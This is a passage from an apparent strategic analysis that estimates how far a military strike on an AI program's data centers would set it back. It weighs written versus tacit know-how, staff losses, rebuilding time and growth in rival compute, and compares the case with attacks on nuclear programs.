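| 75% | 18–22 months | 7 months | 18–26 months |
| 50% | 18–25 months | 14 months | 18–34 months |
| 25% | 18–29 months | 22 months | 24–42 months |
| 10% | 18–31 months | 26 months | 29–47 months |

If 90% of the know-how is written down, the setback is hardly longer than the time needed to replace the machines, and people who say that knowledge survives bombing are right. They can also be right when much less is written down, as long as the team stays together. If the program lost only 10% of its expertise a year, the loss during an 18-month wait for new machines would add less than three months to the setback, even with half of the know-how unwritten.

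The view that a program can lose its knowledge holds only if most of the know-how is unwritten and the attack or its aftermath removes the people who have it. If less than about 38% of the know-how is written down, losing 80% of the expertise sets the program back by more than the 18 months it takes to replace every machine.

If more than about 43% of the know-how is written down and newcomers can learn while the computers are being replaced, a damaged program will not be held up by lost know-how. If newcomers need the new machines before they can learn, about 90% must be written down before losing the staff as well makes little difference. Slow construction makes know-how less likely to be the cause of delay. If a site took 3.6 years to build, the upper end of Epoch's range, newcomers who could learn without it would be ready before it opened, even if nothing had been written down.

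The real share probably differs between tasks. Repeating an older model may belong near the top of the table, because open projects have published enough to help. The newest private methods could belong anywhere in it, because outsiders can't see how good the companies' internal records are.

### Ground lost to a rival

If a program leads its rival by *L* months and the rival carries on undisturbed, it ends up behind by

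*S − L*

months. American models have led Chinese ones by an average of seven months since 2023, on Epoch's figures. A country with that lead that lost 18 months would trail by 11, and one that lost 34 would trail by 27. If the follower were the one attacked, it would trail by 25 or 41.

Measuring the setback in months can understate it, because the rival keeps adding computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened. At that rate it would grow about sixfold in 18 months. Epoch's list of planned sites implies slower growth of about 3.4 times, from 1.1 million of its standard units in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch has also argued, in an analysis of lead times, that compute will grow more slowly as projects take longer to build. At these two rates, a program that lost the largest site and took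 18 months to rebuild it at the same size would reopen with a site between a third and a sixth the size of the new largest.

Out-of-date staff would make this worse. On Epoch's central estimate, a team that learned nothing for 18 months would need 4.8 times as much compute as an up-to-date team to get the same result. Combined with the smaller site, this would put it at a disadvantage of roughly 16 to 28 times. A team that had kept up with the field would face only the disadvantage of the smaller site.

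AI research may also be speeding up. METR measured a pace at Anthropic that was 1.9 times the earlier one. A rival that sustained that pace would make as much progress in 18 months as it previously would have in 34.

Because training methods improve, an up-to-date team with a fifth of its chips left might train a model as good as the one it lost by the time the new data center opened. It would still be well behind its rival. The gap might be smaller than the formula suggests if the team could learn from the leaders' models, but a hostile state might not allow that.

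### Where the nuclear comparison holds and fails

Nuclear history supports the idea that surviving experts cannot make up for a missing physical input. Iraq, for example, could not replace its Osirak reactor. Estimates of an AI program's setback would be as ambiguous as those for Iran, which depend on whether analysts mean the time needed to build one weapon or to rebuild the whole industry.

The comparison with a bomb program fails because the two have different end points. A bomb program needs a scarce material and one working design, and it can keep both once it has them. An AI program needs compute every day to run its models and train their successors. Its rivals also keep improving while it rebuilds, so its saved weights, the nearest equivalent to Iran's canisters of uranium, lose relative value.

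Failure can also do less damage to an AI program than to a bomb program. A bomb that doesn't work is nearly useless, and a designer who cannot test may not find out until it is too late. A disappointing model is still useful, and engineers can find many of their mistakes in small, inexpensive runs.

AI expertise is also easier to replace than weapons-design expertise. The few dozen American weapons designers of the late 1980s worked in secret, whereas competing AI companies constantly hire from one another, and some publish much of what they do.

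Rivals could watch an AI program recover much more easily than they can watch Iran. Epoch estimates the capacity of data centers from the cooling equipment visible to satellites. It reports that its estimates are usually within a factor of 1.5 of other evidence, though the cooling model alone could be off by a factor of two. The estimates above assume a single attack, but an enemy that can follow the rebuilding can also interrupt it. If rebuilding took 18 months and a new strike came every 12, the large site would never open, and the program would have to rely on smaller, scattered ones.

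Nobody has yet attacked a large AI program in this way. Amazon's damaged sites in the Gulf served banks and payment systems (Kahn, 2026), so they are only a partial guide to *M*. The only evidence for *R* comes from companies that were not attacked.
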